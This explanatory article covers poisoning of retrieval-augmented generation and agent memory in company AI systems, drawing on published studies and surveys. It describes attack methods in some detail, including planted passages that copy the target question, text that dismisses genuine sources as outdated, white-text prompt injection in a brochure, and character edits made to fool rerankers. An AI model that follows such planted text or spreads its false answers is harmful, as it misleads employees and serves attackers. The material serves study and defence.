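# Memory poisoning and poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation in company AI systems

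## How company AI systems use retrieval and memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a software system fetches passages relevant to a question, and a large language model uses them to answer it. Companies use RAG so that a general-purpose model can answer from their own policies, contracts and manuals. Some systems also keep persistent memory, which consists of notes that an agent (a model that plans and carries out actions with software tools) stores in one session and reads in later ones. An attacker who can plant text in the documents or the memory can change the system's answers or actions without modifying the model. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning when the target is the document store and memory poisoning when it is the agent's memory.

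Both designs supply information that a language model didn't get from its training. The model learns from a large body of text, and its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned, then stay the same until somebody trains it again. They contain nothing about last week's price list or the company's internal files. Constellation Research's *Beyond RAG* (2026) argues that RAG gave companies a practical way to supply such material without retraining the model.

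### One question through a RAG system

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how much they may spend on a hotel in Germany. The system did most of the work needed to answer before the employee asked. An import program split the company's documents into passages, typically of a few hundred words each. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the model that writes the answers, turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The program then saved the passages and their embeddings in a document index, which the system searches when it needs information. Many companies keep the index in a vector database, which specialises in finding the lists of numbers closest to a given one. An index counts as fixed when only people or scheduled imports, not the agent, add to it.

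When the question arrives, the system runs it through the same embedding model. A component called the retriever scores the stored passages against the question and returns the best *k* of them, the top *k*. The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, each a list of *n* numbers,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}$$

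The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent in space, so only the arrows' directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the hotel question have the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5, and let the index hold three passages:

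| Passage | Embedding | Product with the question | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current travel policy: hotels up to €160 a night | (4, 4, 2) | 28 | 6 | 28 / 30 = 0.93 |
| Old travel policy: hotels up to €130 a night | (6, 3, 2) | 30 | 7 | 30 / 35 = 0.86 |
| Rules on parental leave | (2, −1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 2 / 15 = 0.13 |

With *k* = 2, the retriever returns both travel policies and leaves out parental leave. Without the division by length, the old policy would have come first (30 against 28). The current policy ranks narrowly first because of its wording, not because it is in force. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in subject and phrasing. It does not measure whether a passage is true, up to date or written by anyone with the authority to set a hotel limit.

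The system now combines the developer's instructions, the two passages and the employee's question into a prompt, the text that the language model will process. The model uses the prompt to write an answer, often with a citation. In this case, the passages give two different limits. A good model may use a date on one of the passages to choose the newer limit, but if neither has a date, it has little basis for choosing.

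*Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) describes the problems that appear when a working demonstration is applied to real company data: documents disagree, some are outdated, useful facts sit in spreadsheets and scanned PDFs, and employees have different permissions. Web search engines can use links and clicks to judge a page's authority, but company search has nothing comparable, as Gradient Flow's *The Enterprise Search Reality Check* points out. Whether a new memo from the chief executive outranks a five-year-old engineering policy depends on who is asking and why.

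Developers have extended the basic pipeline. Hybrid retrieval combines embeddings with keyword search, which is better at matching exact contract numbers and product names. Another model then reranks the candidates. Access controls remove passages the employee is not allowed to see. Some systems also search many times for one request. *The retrieval rebuild*, a 2026 article from the technology news site VentureBeat, describes GlassDollar, a startup that helps large manufacturers evaluate other startups. Its system turns one user prompt into several parallel searches over nearly 10 million documents, then merges and reranks the results.

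The article also quotes Herbie Turner, founder of a company that builds patent litigation software on the same design, as saying, "The vector database is the ground truth." This approach is sensible for patent lawyers, who will not act on text they cannot trace to a document, but it also means that the system's answers can be no more reliable than the database's contents.

### What persistent memory adds

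Everything a model takes into account while writing must fit into its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window holds the prompt, the conversation so far and the results of any tools the agent has used. When a session ends, the window's contents are lost unless a program has saved them. If a long session overflows the window, many agents use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary that the agent relies on from then on.

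Long-term storage is outside the context window and remains after the session ends. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks, described to VentureBeat a stack with the context window at the top and, at the base, a vector database of millions of entries, far too many to fit in any window. New caching and compression layers are appearing between the two.

Developers commonly distinguish three kinds of content in an agent's memory, roughly following psychologists' categories of human memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the business, for instance that the finance director wants all figures in euros. Experience memory holds records of earlier tasks and their results. An agent might record that it tried the old reporting system in March, got incomplete sales data, and found the full set in the new one. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things,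 such as preparing the monthly expense report by exporting the card transactions, matching them to receipts, and sending the exceptions to the department head. In practice, one saved note can belong to all three kinds.

A memory write saves something from a session to this store. In some designs, the agent decides that a remark is worth keeping and uses a tool to save it. In others, a background process goes through the finished conversation and picks out what looks useful. Microsoft offers a version of the second design. Its long-term memory store for Foundry Agent Service, released in preview, automatically extracts, consolidates and retrieves what the system learns about a user, according to InfoQ's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* news page.

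An agent reads its memory in one of two ways. A short profile can be loaded in full into every new session. A larger store has to be searched, and the agent then fetches old notes much as a RAG system fetches passages, often with the same embeddings and cosine formula. A memory store and a document index can therefore be nearly identical software, but they differ in who writes to them. A person or an import job puts the travel policy into the index, whereas the agent writes its own notes from whatever came up in the session, including the user's remarks as well as emails, web pages and files that outsiders produced.

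### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a purchasing assistant might compare three suppliers' brochures, one of which contains a line in white type on a white page telling AI systems to recommend that supplier. A human reader would not see the line, and would dismiss it if they did, but the assistant may follow it.

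It can go wrong in this way because the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages, the saved memories and the user's question all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's words priority over words found in a document. This training helps, but it produces a learned tendency that is stronger in some models than in others. No component of the model checks where a sentence came from before the sentence affects the output.

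Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web form fields meant for names, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately. The database settles what the command is before it handles the name, so the name can never become part of the command. Nobody has found an equally clean separation for language models, partly because users sometimes want them to take instructions from documents, as when an employee tells an assistant to follow the steps in an attached checklist. The system has to distinguish that checklist from the brochure, whose instructions it should ignore, even though both are just text.

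A planted text can also cause a wrong answer without containing any instructions, for example by stating a false hotel limit in the style of an ordinary policy.

### How much company AI rests on retrieval

Writers often state that a growing share of enterprise AI uses RAG. The most widely cited figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose 2024 survey of 600 IT decision-makers reportedly found that 51% of companies used RAG, up from 31% a year earlier.

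Menlo's next report did not continue that series. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) is based on a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers. It describes prompt design, the careful wording of instructions, as the dominant way of adapting a model and places RAG second, but its text gives no percentage for either. The surveys also covered different populations, since *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2023), from the base year, drew on more than 450 executives in the United States and Europe, while the 2025 survey included only US companies that were already using AI tools. Menlo is not a neutral party either, as it discloses investments in Pinecone, which sells vector databases, and Anthropic, which sells models.

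VentureBeat's *The AI context gap* reports a more recent survey, from June 2026, that asked 101 people at organisations with more than 100 employees what their AI agents mainly use to understand company data. The most common answer was RAG over documents or a vector index (38%), followed by a governed semantic layer (21%), which is a central set of agreed definitions for terms such as "revenue" or "active customer". Another 14% mixed several approaches, 10% had agents query live systems directly, 6% loaded long documents straight into the context window, and 2% relied only on the model's general knowledge.

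VentureBeat has no retrieval product to sell, though it does need newsworthy findings for its survey series. The sample is a larger problem. The respondents chose themselves, 62% worked at organisations of 101 to 1,000 employees, and VentureBeat describes them as people actively setting up this kind of infrastructure, so one would expect RAG to do well among them. Even a random sample of 101 would give the 38% figure a margin of error of more than nine points either way. VentureBeat calls the results directional.

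Estimates of RAG use also depend on what respondents are asked. In the same survey, only 13% said that they run no RAG in production, so up to 87% run at least some. K2view's *GenAI adoption 2024* (2024), a software vendor's survey of 300 companies already putting generative AI to work, found that a similar share, 86%, augment their models with methods such as RAG. The figures 38%, 51% and 86% can therefore all describe the same market, depending on whether respondents are asked about their main source of context, adoption, or any augmentation.

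It seems safe to say that RAG is common, but it is less clear whether its share is still growing. VentureBeat's figures from early 2026 suggest a decline, if anything. *The retrieval rebuild* reports that the share of respondents without any RAG in production rose from 8.6% in January to 22.2% in March. With 45 to 58 respondents a month, those percentages fit 5 people out of 58 and then 10 out of 45. The January group also leaned towards technology companies. A different sample gave 13% in June, so the spring rise may have been noise.

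The evidence is better for changes in how companies do retrieval. In June, 40% of respondents used OpenAI's file search and 38% used Google's Vertex AI Search, both of which come from the company that supplies the model. Specialised vector databases were all used far less. *The retrieval rebuild* found that four of the best-known (Weaviate, Milvus, Pinecone and Qdrant) lost share over the first quarter. Activant Capital's *The Memory Moat* (2026), an investor's paper, attributes the shift partly to pricing and partly to the work of keeping two databases in sync, which companies can avoid now that a free extension lets the widely used Postgres database store embeddings alongside ordinary records. InfoQ reports that Amazon has also built vector search into its basic file storage, which can hold up to 2 billion embeddings in one index.

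These systems still use documents to answer questions. The passages are now stored somewhere else, and anyone who could plant one before can probably still do so. The move may matter more for defenders, since a company that rents the whole pipeline from its model provider has less control over how the pipeline scores and filters passages.

In the same survey, buyers most often looked for a retrieval system that made it easy to get data in (36%), while access control and retrieval accuracy got 23% each. Security gets more attention once a system is running, with 38% saying they track security and access control, second only to the correctness of answers.

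A model that can process a million tokens at once could in principle let a company paste in its documents and skip the search, but few companies do this. The share of VentureBeat's respondents who expected long context to become the main design fell from 15.5% in January to 6.7% in March (nine people and then three, by the same arithmetic). Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, give cost as a reason, because the company would pay to process all that text again with every question. Size is another reason, since GlassDollar's 10 million documents, at a modest 500 tokens each, come to 5 billion tokens, or five thousand windows of a million. A pasted document can also carry a false statement or an injected instruction, just as a retrieved one can.

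Vendors have begun to discuss what comes after plain RAG. The summary of *Moving Beyond RAG with Precomputed Context* (2026), a Software Engineering Daily podcast episode with Pinecone's vice president of engineering, lists familiar complaints about irrelevant passages, repeated lookups and inconsistent answers to the same question. The proposed remedy is to prepare context in advance. Pinecone has a commercial interest in this remedy, but VentureBeat's respondents, most of whom do not use Pinecone, report related problems. In the June survey, 57% had traced at least one confident but wrong answer to missing or inconsistent context within six months, with no attacker involved.

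Agent memory is the remaining trend, and the one with the poorest data. The prevailing view in 2026 is that memory and retrieval do different jobs: memory gives an agent continuity from one session to the next, while retrieval searches a large and changing body of documents. Some enthusiasts had expected memory to replace retrieval. According to the consultancy Okoone, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner describes long context as an agent's short-term memory and vector databases as the persistent storage underneath.

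It is unknown how many companies run agents with persistent memory. Neither Menlo nor VentureBeat reports a figure, and even the number of agents is disputed. In *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), by the enterprise search seller ChapsVision, 51% of 740 senior leaders at large companies said they had agents in live production, but the report presents this result under a heading about an adoption "misconception". Tully and colleagues counted only agents that plan, act, observe the result and adapt. In late 2025, 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments met that stricter test. ChapsVision's figure counts companies and Tully's counts deployments, but most of the gap probably comes from how loosely people use the word "agent". Many agents may also keep no memory. VentureBeat's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) describes companies running into trouble because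 they built agents on stateless infrastructure, which by default retains nothing from one request to the next. Products such as Microsoft's memory store are meant to supply the missing memory.

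## How a planted document changes an answer

In a real company, only someone who can get text into the document index can attempt corpus poisoning. Researchers mostly assume that access and study what one or a few planted passages can do once they are in the index.

### Who can add text to a company's index

Staff with edit rights can plant a document most directly. They can change a wiki page or upload a file to a shared folder, and the next import will add the planted passage to the index. Anyone who has stolen one of their passwords can do the same. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the insider as its example of an attacker on a private company database.

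Outsiders can sometimes write to the index without breaking in. If a company indexes its support tickets so that the assistant can find how staff solved earlier problems, every customer who files a ticket adds text to the index. Incoming emails and web form submissions do the same if an import job collects them. The company may never have thought of these channels as write access to the index.

Some indexes also include public web pages, such as trade news or competitors' product pages. An attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler to collect it, or edit a page that other people maintain. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, deliberately conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Attackers can also plant documents through a data supplier, so a company that imports a supplier's product sheets depends on the supplier's security as well as its own.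 *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) lists a compromised upstream source as one route, alongside wiki edits and uploads to a shared repository.

An employee can read the documents that a false passage will compete with, but a customer filing a ticket usually can't. The published attacks generally assume an attacker in the customer's position, who can add a few passages but cannot read, change or delete anything already in the index.

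### Two conditions for a planted text

In PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues present as the first attack of this kind, the attacker starts by choosing a target question and a target answer. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. For the company assistant, the question might be how much an employee may spend on a hotel in Germany, and the target answer might be €400 instead of the correct €160.

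Let there be *M* target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with target answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$. Call the honest passages in the index $D$ and the planted ones $\Gamma$, with *N* planted texts for each question. Write $\mathcal{E}_k(Q;D\cup\Gamma)$ for the top *k* passages that the retriever returns for question $Q$ from the poisoned index. The attacker looks for the planted texts that achieve

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\;\mathcal{E}_k(Q_i;D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\,\big]$$

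The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate over the target questions.

The attacker cannot solve this directly, because that would require seeing the index and the inside of the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions that an attacker can work on separately for each planted text *P*:

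- **Retrieval condition:** *P* is among the top *k* passages for the target question, or $P\in\mathcal{E}_k(Q;D\cup\Gamma)$.
- **Generation condition:** the model gives the target answer when *P* is the only passage it has, or $\mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$.

The generation condition tests whether a text can produce the target answer by itself, but the attacker needs it to do so alongside legitimate passages. A text that fails this test is unlikely to work alongside them, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

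Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. When Zou and colleagues planted texts containing only the target question, the retriever returned all of them, but the attack succeeded for only 3% of questions from one dataset because the texts contained no answer. When they planted false statements without the question, the retriever returned only 48% of the texts, and the success rate was 69%. They solved this by joining two pieces, $P=S\oplus I$, where *S* is meant to get the text retrieved and *I* is meant to make the language model give the false answer.

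The attacker first writes the generation part *I* with the help of their own language model. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 produce a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer. They then gave a model that passage as its only context, asked the target question, and tried again if the model did not give the target answer. This took between one and three attempts per text on average. The attacker does not need to query the company's system for this step.

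The two versions of the attack differ in the retrieval part *S*. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries, so Zou and colleagues used the target question itself as *S*, reasoning that no other text would be more similar to it.

In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. This is realistic when a company uses a public embedding model, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker can then calculate how each word affects the similarity score and search for

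$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\;\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn the question and the text into embeddings. The search begins with the question and swaps words to raise the score. It tends to leave a garbled string in front of a fluent sentence, which a human reader would notice. Restricting the swaps to synonyms keeps the text more readable, but raised the computing time from 26 to 64 seconds per text and lowered the success rate from 97% to 93% in one comparison.

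### Results on three public datasets

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard question datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS-MARCO pairs Bing queries with web documents. The researchers picked 100 target questions from each dataset, planted five texts per question, and set *k*, the number of texts retrieved, to 5. They counted an attack as a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

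| Dataset | Passages in the index | Black-box success, PaLM 2 | Black-box range, eight models | White-box success, PaLM 2 | White-box range, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% | 97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% | 94% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% | 90% | 74–93% |

Without an attack, the default system, which used Google's PaLM 2, answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the same questions correctly. Knowing the retriever's parameters helped the attacker little, because copying the question into the text already got between 89% and 100% of the planted texts into the top five. The white-box version, which used those parameters, added garbled strings that may have made some texts less convincing.

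Searching replies for the target answer slightly overstates the attack's success. When Zou and colleagues read GPT-4's replies themselves, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Some of the planted texts had set their false claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 repeated that qualification and then gave the real answer as well.

The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, with black-box success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. This was an early sign that a system's design affects how often the attack works.

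### Why a few passages among millions are enough

Five planted texts among 2,681,468 passages is about 1.9 per million. That share has almost no bearing on the outcome, because the language model receives only the *k* passages retrieved from the index. With *k* = 5, the planted texts can make up all of them.

A planted text only has to outscore the legitimate passages close to its target question to enter the top *k*. Passages about parental leave or pump maintenance score low for a question about hotels, whether the index holds a hundred of them or ten million. Zou and colleagues tested this on an index of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, and the black-box attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the target questions.

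Suppose that, for the hotel question, the current travel policy scores 0.93 and the old one 0.86, as before. The planted texts begin with that question, so they score between 0.96 and 0.98. All the scores are invented.

| Rank | Five planted texts, *k* = 5 | One planted text, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text: €400 (0.98) | Planted text: €400 (0.98) |
| 2 | Planted text: €400 (0.98) | Current travel policy: €160 (0.93) |
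| 3 | Planted text: €400 (0.97) | Old travel policy: €130 (0.86) |
| 4 | Planted text: €400 (0.97) | Travel questions and answers: €160 (0.84) |
| 5 | Planted text: €400 (0.96) | How to file an expense claim (0.80) |
| 6 | Outside the top 5: current travel policy (0.93) | Preferred hotels in Berlin (0.77) |
| 7 | Outside the top 5: old travel policy (0.86) | Guide to the booking tool (0.74) |
| 8 | Outside the top 5: travel questions and answers (0.84) | Meal allowances abroad (0.71) |
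| 9 | Outside the top 5: how to file an expense claim (0.80) | Rail travel in Germany (0.69) |
| 10 | Outside the top 5: preferred hotels in Berlin (0.77) | Travel to conferences (0.66) |

With five planted texts and *k* = 5, all five passages the model receives give €400, so even a careful model has nothing in its context to suggest a problem. With one planted text and *k* = 10, the attacker's text is easier to get retrieved, because it only needs a score above 0.66. But the model also receives two passages that give €160 and one that gives €130, so the answer depends on how the model handles the conflict, not just on ranking.

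The narrow targeting also makes the attack hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. In the black-box version, planted texts were retrieved for 0.3% of the questions and changed none of the answers. In the white-box version, they were retrieved for 0.9% of the questions and changed 0.4% of the answers. An administrator who tested the assistant with a few ordinary questions would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

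### The case against five texts in five slots

The main criticism of PoisonedRAG is that its usual setup corresponds to the left-hand column of that table. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that planting enough texts to outnumber the honest evidence takes a lot of effort and raises the risk of detection. They found that, for most of 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them. Korn adds that such a test cannot show whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence, because the model receives none.

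The criticism is fair for the headline figures, but the attack can succeed even when planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. On Natural Questions, the black-box success rate was 48% with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Retrieving more passages weakened the attack but did not stop it. With five planted passages among 50 retrieved, it succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

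Zhang and colleagues then designed CorruptRAG, an attack that plants exactly one text per question. The text begins with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG's black-box version. It then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data, whereas PoisonedRAG's text only states the false answer. Honest passages that give the correct answer then seem consistent with the planted text, because it has already explained them as outdated. The attacker has to know the correct answer to write such a text.

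One form of CorruptRAG, CorruptRAG-AS, fills in a fixed template, and the other, CorruptRAG-AK, has a language model rewrite the result as fluent prose. With GPT-4o-mini answering Natural Questions from five retrieved passages, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded for 97% of 100 target questions and CorruptRAG-AK for 95%. Across four OpenAI models and all three datasets, the rates ranged from 84% to 98%. PoisonedRAG's black-box version, also limited to one planted text, succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on Natural Questions. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG's success, so extra unpoisoned passages alone did little to protect an ordinary RAG system.

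*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, another single-document attack, designed for questions that involve several linked facts, where one false sentence may not be enough. The planted document presents a chain of supporting evidence in authoritative language to compete with both genuine documents and what the model learned in training. Chang and colleagues report that, across six language models, AuthChain had higher success rates than earlier attacks.

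*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison of these methods, with each attack limited to one text per question and tested on four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. AuthChain succeeded for 80% to 83% of the Natural Questions targets, 67% to 70% on HotpotQA and 53% to 61% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK reached 73% to 77% and PoisonedRAG 30% to 46%. The paper's own attack did best, with 86% to 91%. It invents a series of events and a list of institutions to explain why the accepted answer has changed.

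These figures are weak evidence about large indexes. The Natural Questions index in this test held at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the attacks may not all have been tested on the same questions. Still, the comparison suggests that the wording of a planted text matters a lot when there is only one. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's texts ranked first more often than AuthChain's or the team's own, but they changed far fewer answers.

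### One planted text against four system designs

Korn, who published the comparison in May 2026, asked how much the system around the language model matters. Korn took 921 questions from Natural Questions, keeping only those for which ordinary retrieval finds correct evidence in the top ten, and left out 229 whose false answer might also count as right. The index held about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Each attack used one planted text per question, and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, ran all four designs:

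- **Plain RAG** fetches ten passages and answers in one step.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model search repeatedly, reword its queries and open individual documents until it decides that it has enough.
- **Multi-agent debate** gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy draws up the final answer. Korn rebuilt an existing system, MADAM-RAG, for this.
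- **A recursive language model** works on a much larger body of text, typically about 2,600 passages from every Wikipedia article that the search turned up. It writes small programs to inspect and compare parts of the text, and calls itself on those parts.

Every design answered the questions three times, once with a clean index, once with a plain false passage added to it, and once with a CorruptRAG-AK text added instead. The plain passage was an encyclopedia-style paragraph containing the wrong answer, with no attempt to raise its similarity score. Korn also treats it as a stand-in for the outdated and mistaken documents that companies already have. Both planted texts contained the same wrong answer and differed only in how they were written.

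An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the target answer and did not settle on the correct one. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly with a clean index.

| Design | Correct with a clean index | Success of CorruptRAG-AK | Success of a plain false passage, when it reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
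| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Plain RAG, agentic RAG and the recursive model were about equally accurate on a clean index, so general competence doesn't explain the spread of nearly 58 points under attack. A plain false passage succeeded 49.3% of the time against plain RAG, close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues found for one planted passage among five. The models, the number of passages and the scoring all differed, so the close match is partly luck, but both results suggest that a single plain false passage succeeds about half the time.

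#### Framing against retrieval

CorruptRAG-AK has two advantages over a plain false passage. It begins with the target question, which got it in front of the model almost every time, while the plain passage reached plain RAG for only about 61.5% of questions. It also discredits the competing sources. Korn separated these advantages by looking at the questions for which both planted texts had reached the model in their respective runs. If $Q_\cap$ is that set of questions and ASR the attack success rate, then

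$$\text{framing effect}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{CorruptRAG}}(Q_\cap)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q_\cap)$$

$$\text{retrieval effect}=\big(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{CorruptRAG}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}\big)-\text{framing effect}$$

The rates in the brackets on the second line cover all 921 questions. For plain RAG, they were 83.0% and 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 points. Framing accounted for 32.2 of those points and retrieval for the other 18.0.

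| Design | Total gap | Framing effect | Retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Recursive language model | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Multi-agent debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

Persuasive framing mattered more than retrieval tuning in every design except the debate, where framing made no measurable difference. Korn suggests that passing each document through its own copy of the model may remove the persuasive wording before the final answer. The debate still failed on about half of the questions where a planted text got through, regardless of how that text was written.

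The agentic design shows the opposite pattern. It coped well with a plain false passage, probably because further searches found genuine passages that outnumbered it. A planted text weakens that advantage if it gives reasons in advance to dismiss the genuine passages. Agentic RAG repeated distinctive wording from the attack, such as the claim that other sources were outdated, in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

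#### How much weight the comparison can bear

Korn counts an attack as successful even when the reply presents both answers without choosing, and this affects the ranking. The debate design had 478 successful attacks out of 921, but only 14 of its replies chose a wrong answer, and more than half offered several answers. Counting only replies that chose a wrong answer, whether or not it was the attacker's, gives 668 for plain RAG (73%), 270 for agentic RAG and 269 for the recursive model (29% each). The recursive model's apparent lead over agentic RAG then disappears. This may well be the more useful count for a company, because an employee who sees both €160 and €400 at least knows to check. With the two designs level on this count, agentic RAG has the advantage of being faster, with a median of 11 seconds per question against 79.5 for the recursive model. Plain RAG took 6.4 seconds.

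The recursive model also had far more genuine passages to draw on. One false passage among 2,600 may have less effect than one among ten regardless of how the system reasons, and Korn's experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra passages from that of the reasoning. Korn's version of the debate system answered only 56.6% of questions correctly with a clean index, well below what the system's original developers reported, so its results may reflect a poor copy of the design.

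All four designs ran on one small model, GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might narrow the gaps between them. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted poisoning much better than others. GPT-5-mini had also probably learned many of the answers during training, since the questions come from Wikipedia. When it replied correctly under attack, it may have recalled the answer instead of weighing the evidence, which would make the attacks look weaker than they would be on unfamiliar material.

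GPT-5-mini also judged the replies. It agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 replies, which is good enough to support the large differences between designs. It was much less reliable at identifying replies that both gave the correct answer and warned about a suspicious source, and only about 48.5% of the replies it put in this category belonged there. It counted 7.5% of plain RAG's replies to CorruptRAG-AK and 21.6% of the debate's as such replies, but the true figures are probably about half of those, so warnings were rare in every design.

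The planted texts were the same for every design. An attacker who knew that a company used an agent or a debate could tailor the texts to that system, so these success rates are better read as minimums for a determined attacker.

### What a reranker changes

Many company systems put a reranker between the retriever and the language model. The retriever compares separate embeddings of the question and each passage, which is fast but coarse. The reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can account for how their words relate. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for the hundred that the retriever ranks highest.

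In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how adding a reranker affects existing attacks. Their retriever fetched 100 passages, a small reranker, MiniLM, picked the best five, and the open model Llama3-8B answered. They planted five texts per question. The table gives success rates without and with the reranker for these attacks and for two new ones they designed to get past it.

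| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% → 34.8% | 47.4% → 24.4% | 73.4% → 35.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% → 3.0% | 83.6% → 5.0% | 91.4% → 10.4% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% → 27.2% | 88.4% → 5.6% | 91.8% → 16.2% |
| New attack, wording only | 91.8% → 63.0% | 80.2% → 40.6% | 88.6% → 73.2% |
| New attack, wording and character edits | 82.2% → 72.2% | 74.6% → 53.0% | 85.6% → 72.8% |

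The reranker stopped most of the older attacks even though nobody had trained it to recognise poisoned text. CorruptRAG-AS was the least successful attack, perhaps because its remarks about outdated sources have little to do with the question. A reranker that favours focused, coherent answers would rank such a text low.

Two features of the experiment probably make the protection look stronger than a company would get by default. Yang and colleagues first trained the reranker further on 1,000 questions from the same dataset, which requires suitable examples and some effort. They also added the user's question to all 100 candidate passages before reranking. This removes the advantage planted texts gain from containing the question, but it is not standard in reranking. The results do not show how well an ordinary reranker would protect a system without these steps.

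The new attacks regained much of the lost success rate. The wording-only version needs no access to the reranker. It uses the kind of writing that rerankers tend to score highly, a focused paragraph in an encyclopedia's tone with the false answer at the start. In the other version, the attacker also changes a few characters (about 1% of the text on Natural Questions), choosing them by calculating their effect on the reranker's score. With only one planted text per question, this version succeeded for 58.6% of questions on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

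When Yang and colleagues replaced embedding-based search with keyword search, the stronger attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 72.2% to 48.6%. They did not test a combination of the two, which many companies use.

### From Wikipedia questions to company files

All of these success rates come from public datasets, and a company's files differ from Wikipedia in ways that could help or hinder an attacker.

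The most important difference is probably what the model learned in training. Its training data may include who wrote a famous song, which can help it resist a planted passage, but not the company's hotel limit. For the hotel limit, it has only the retrieved passages to rely on, so it should be easier to mislead. Korn's caution about recalled answers also suggests this.

Company files may also contain fewer genuine documents on a given question. Wikipedia repeats many facts across articles, whereas a discount agreed with one customer might appear in only one contract. An agent that ran more searches would then find nothing to corroborate that contract. A planted document's claim that earlier sources are outdated would also attract less suspicion, because companies routinely replace policies and announce the changes in memos, while encyclopedia articles have less reason to declare other articles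 wrong.

Other differences make the attacker's work harder. In the experiments, the attacker knows the exact wording of the target question, while someone attacking a company has to guess how employees will phrase theirs. This seems to be a modest obstacle, since the black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87% when Zou and colleagues reworded the target questions after planting their texts. CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which an outsider may not. An attacker who doesn't know it could plant a plain false passage instead, at a lower success rate.

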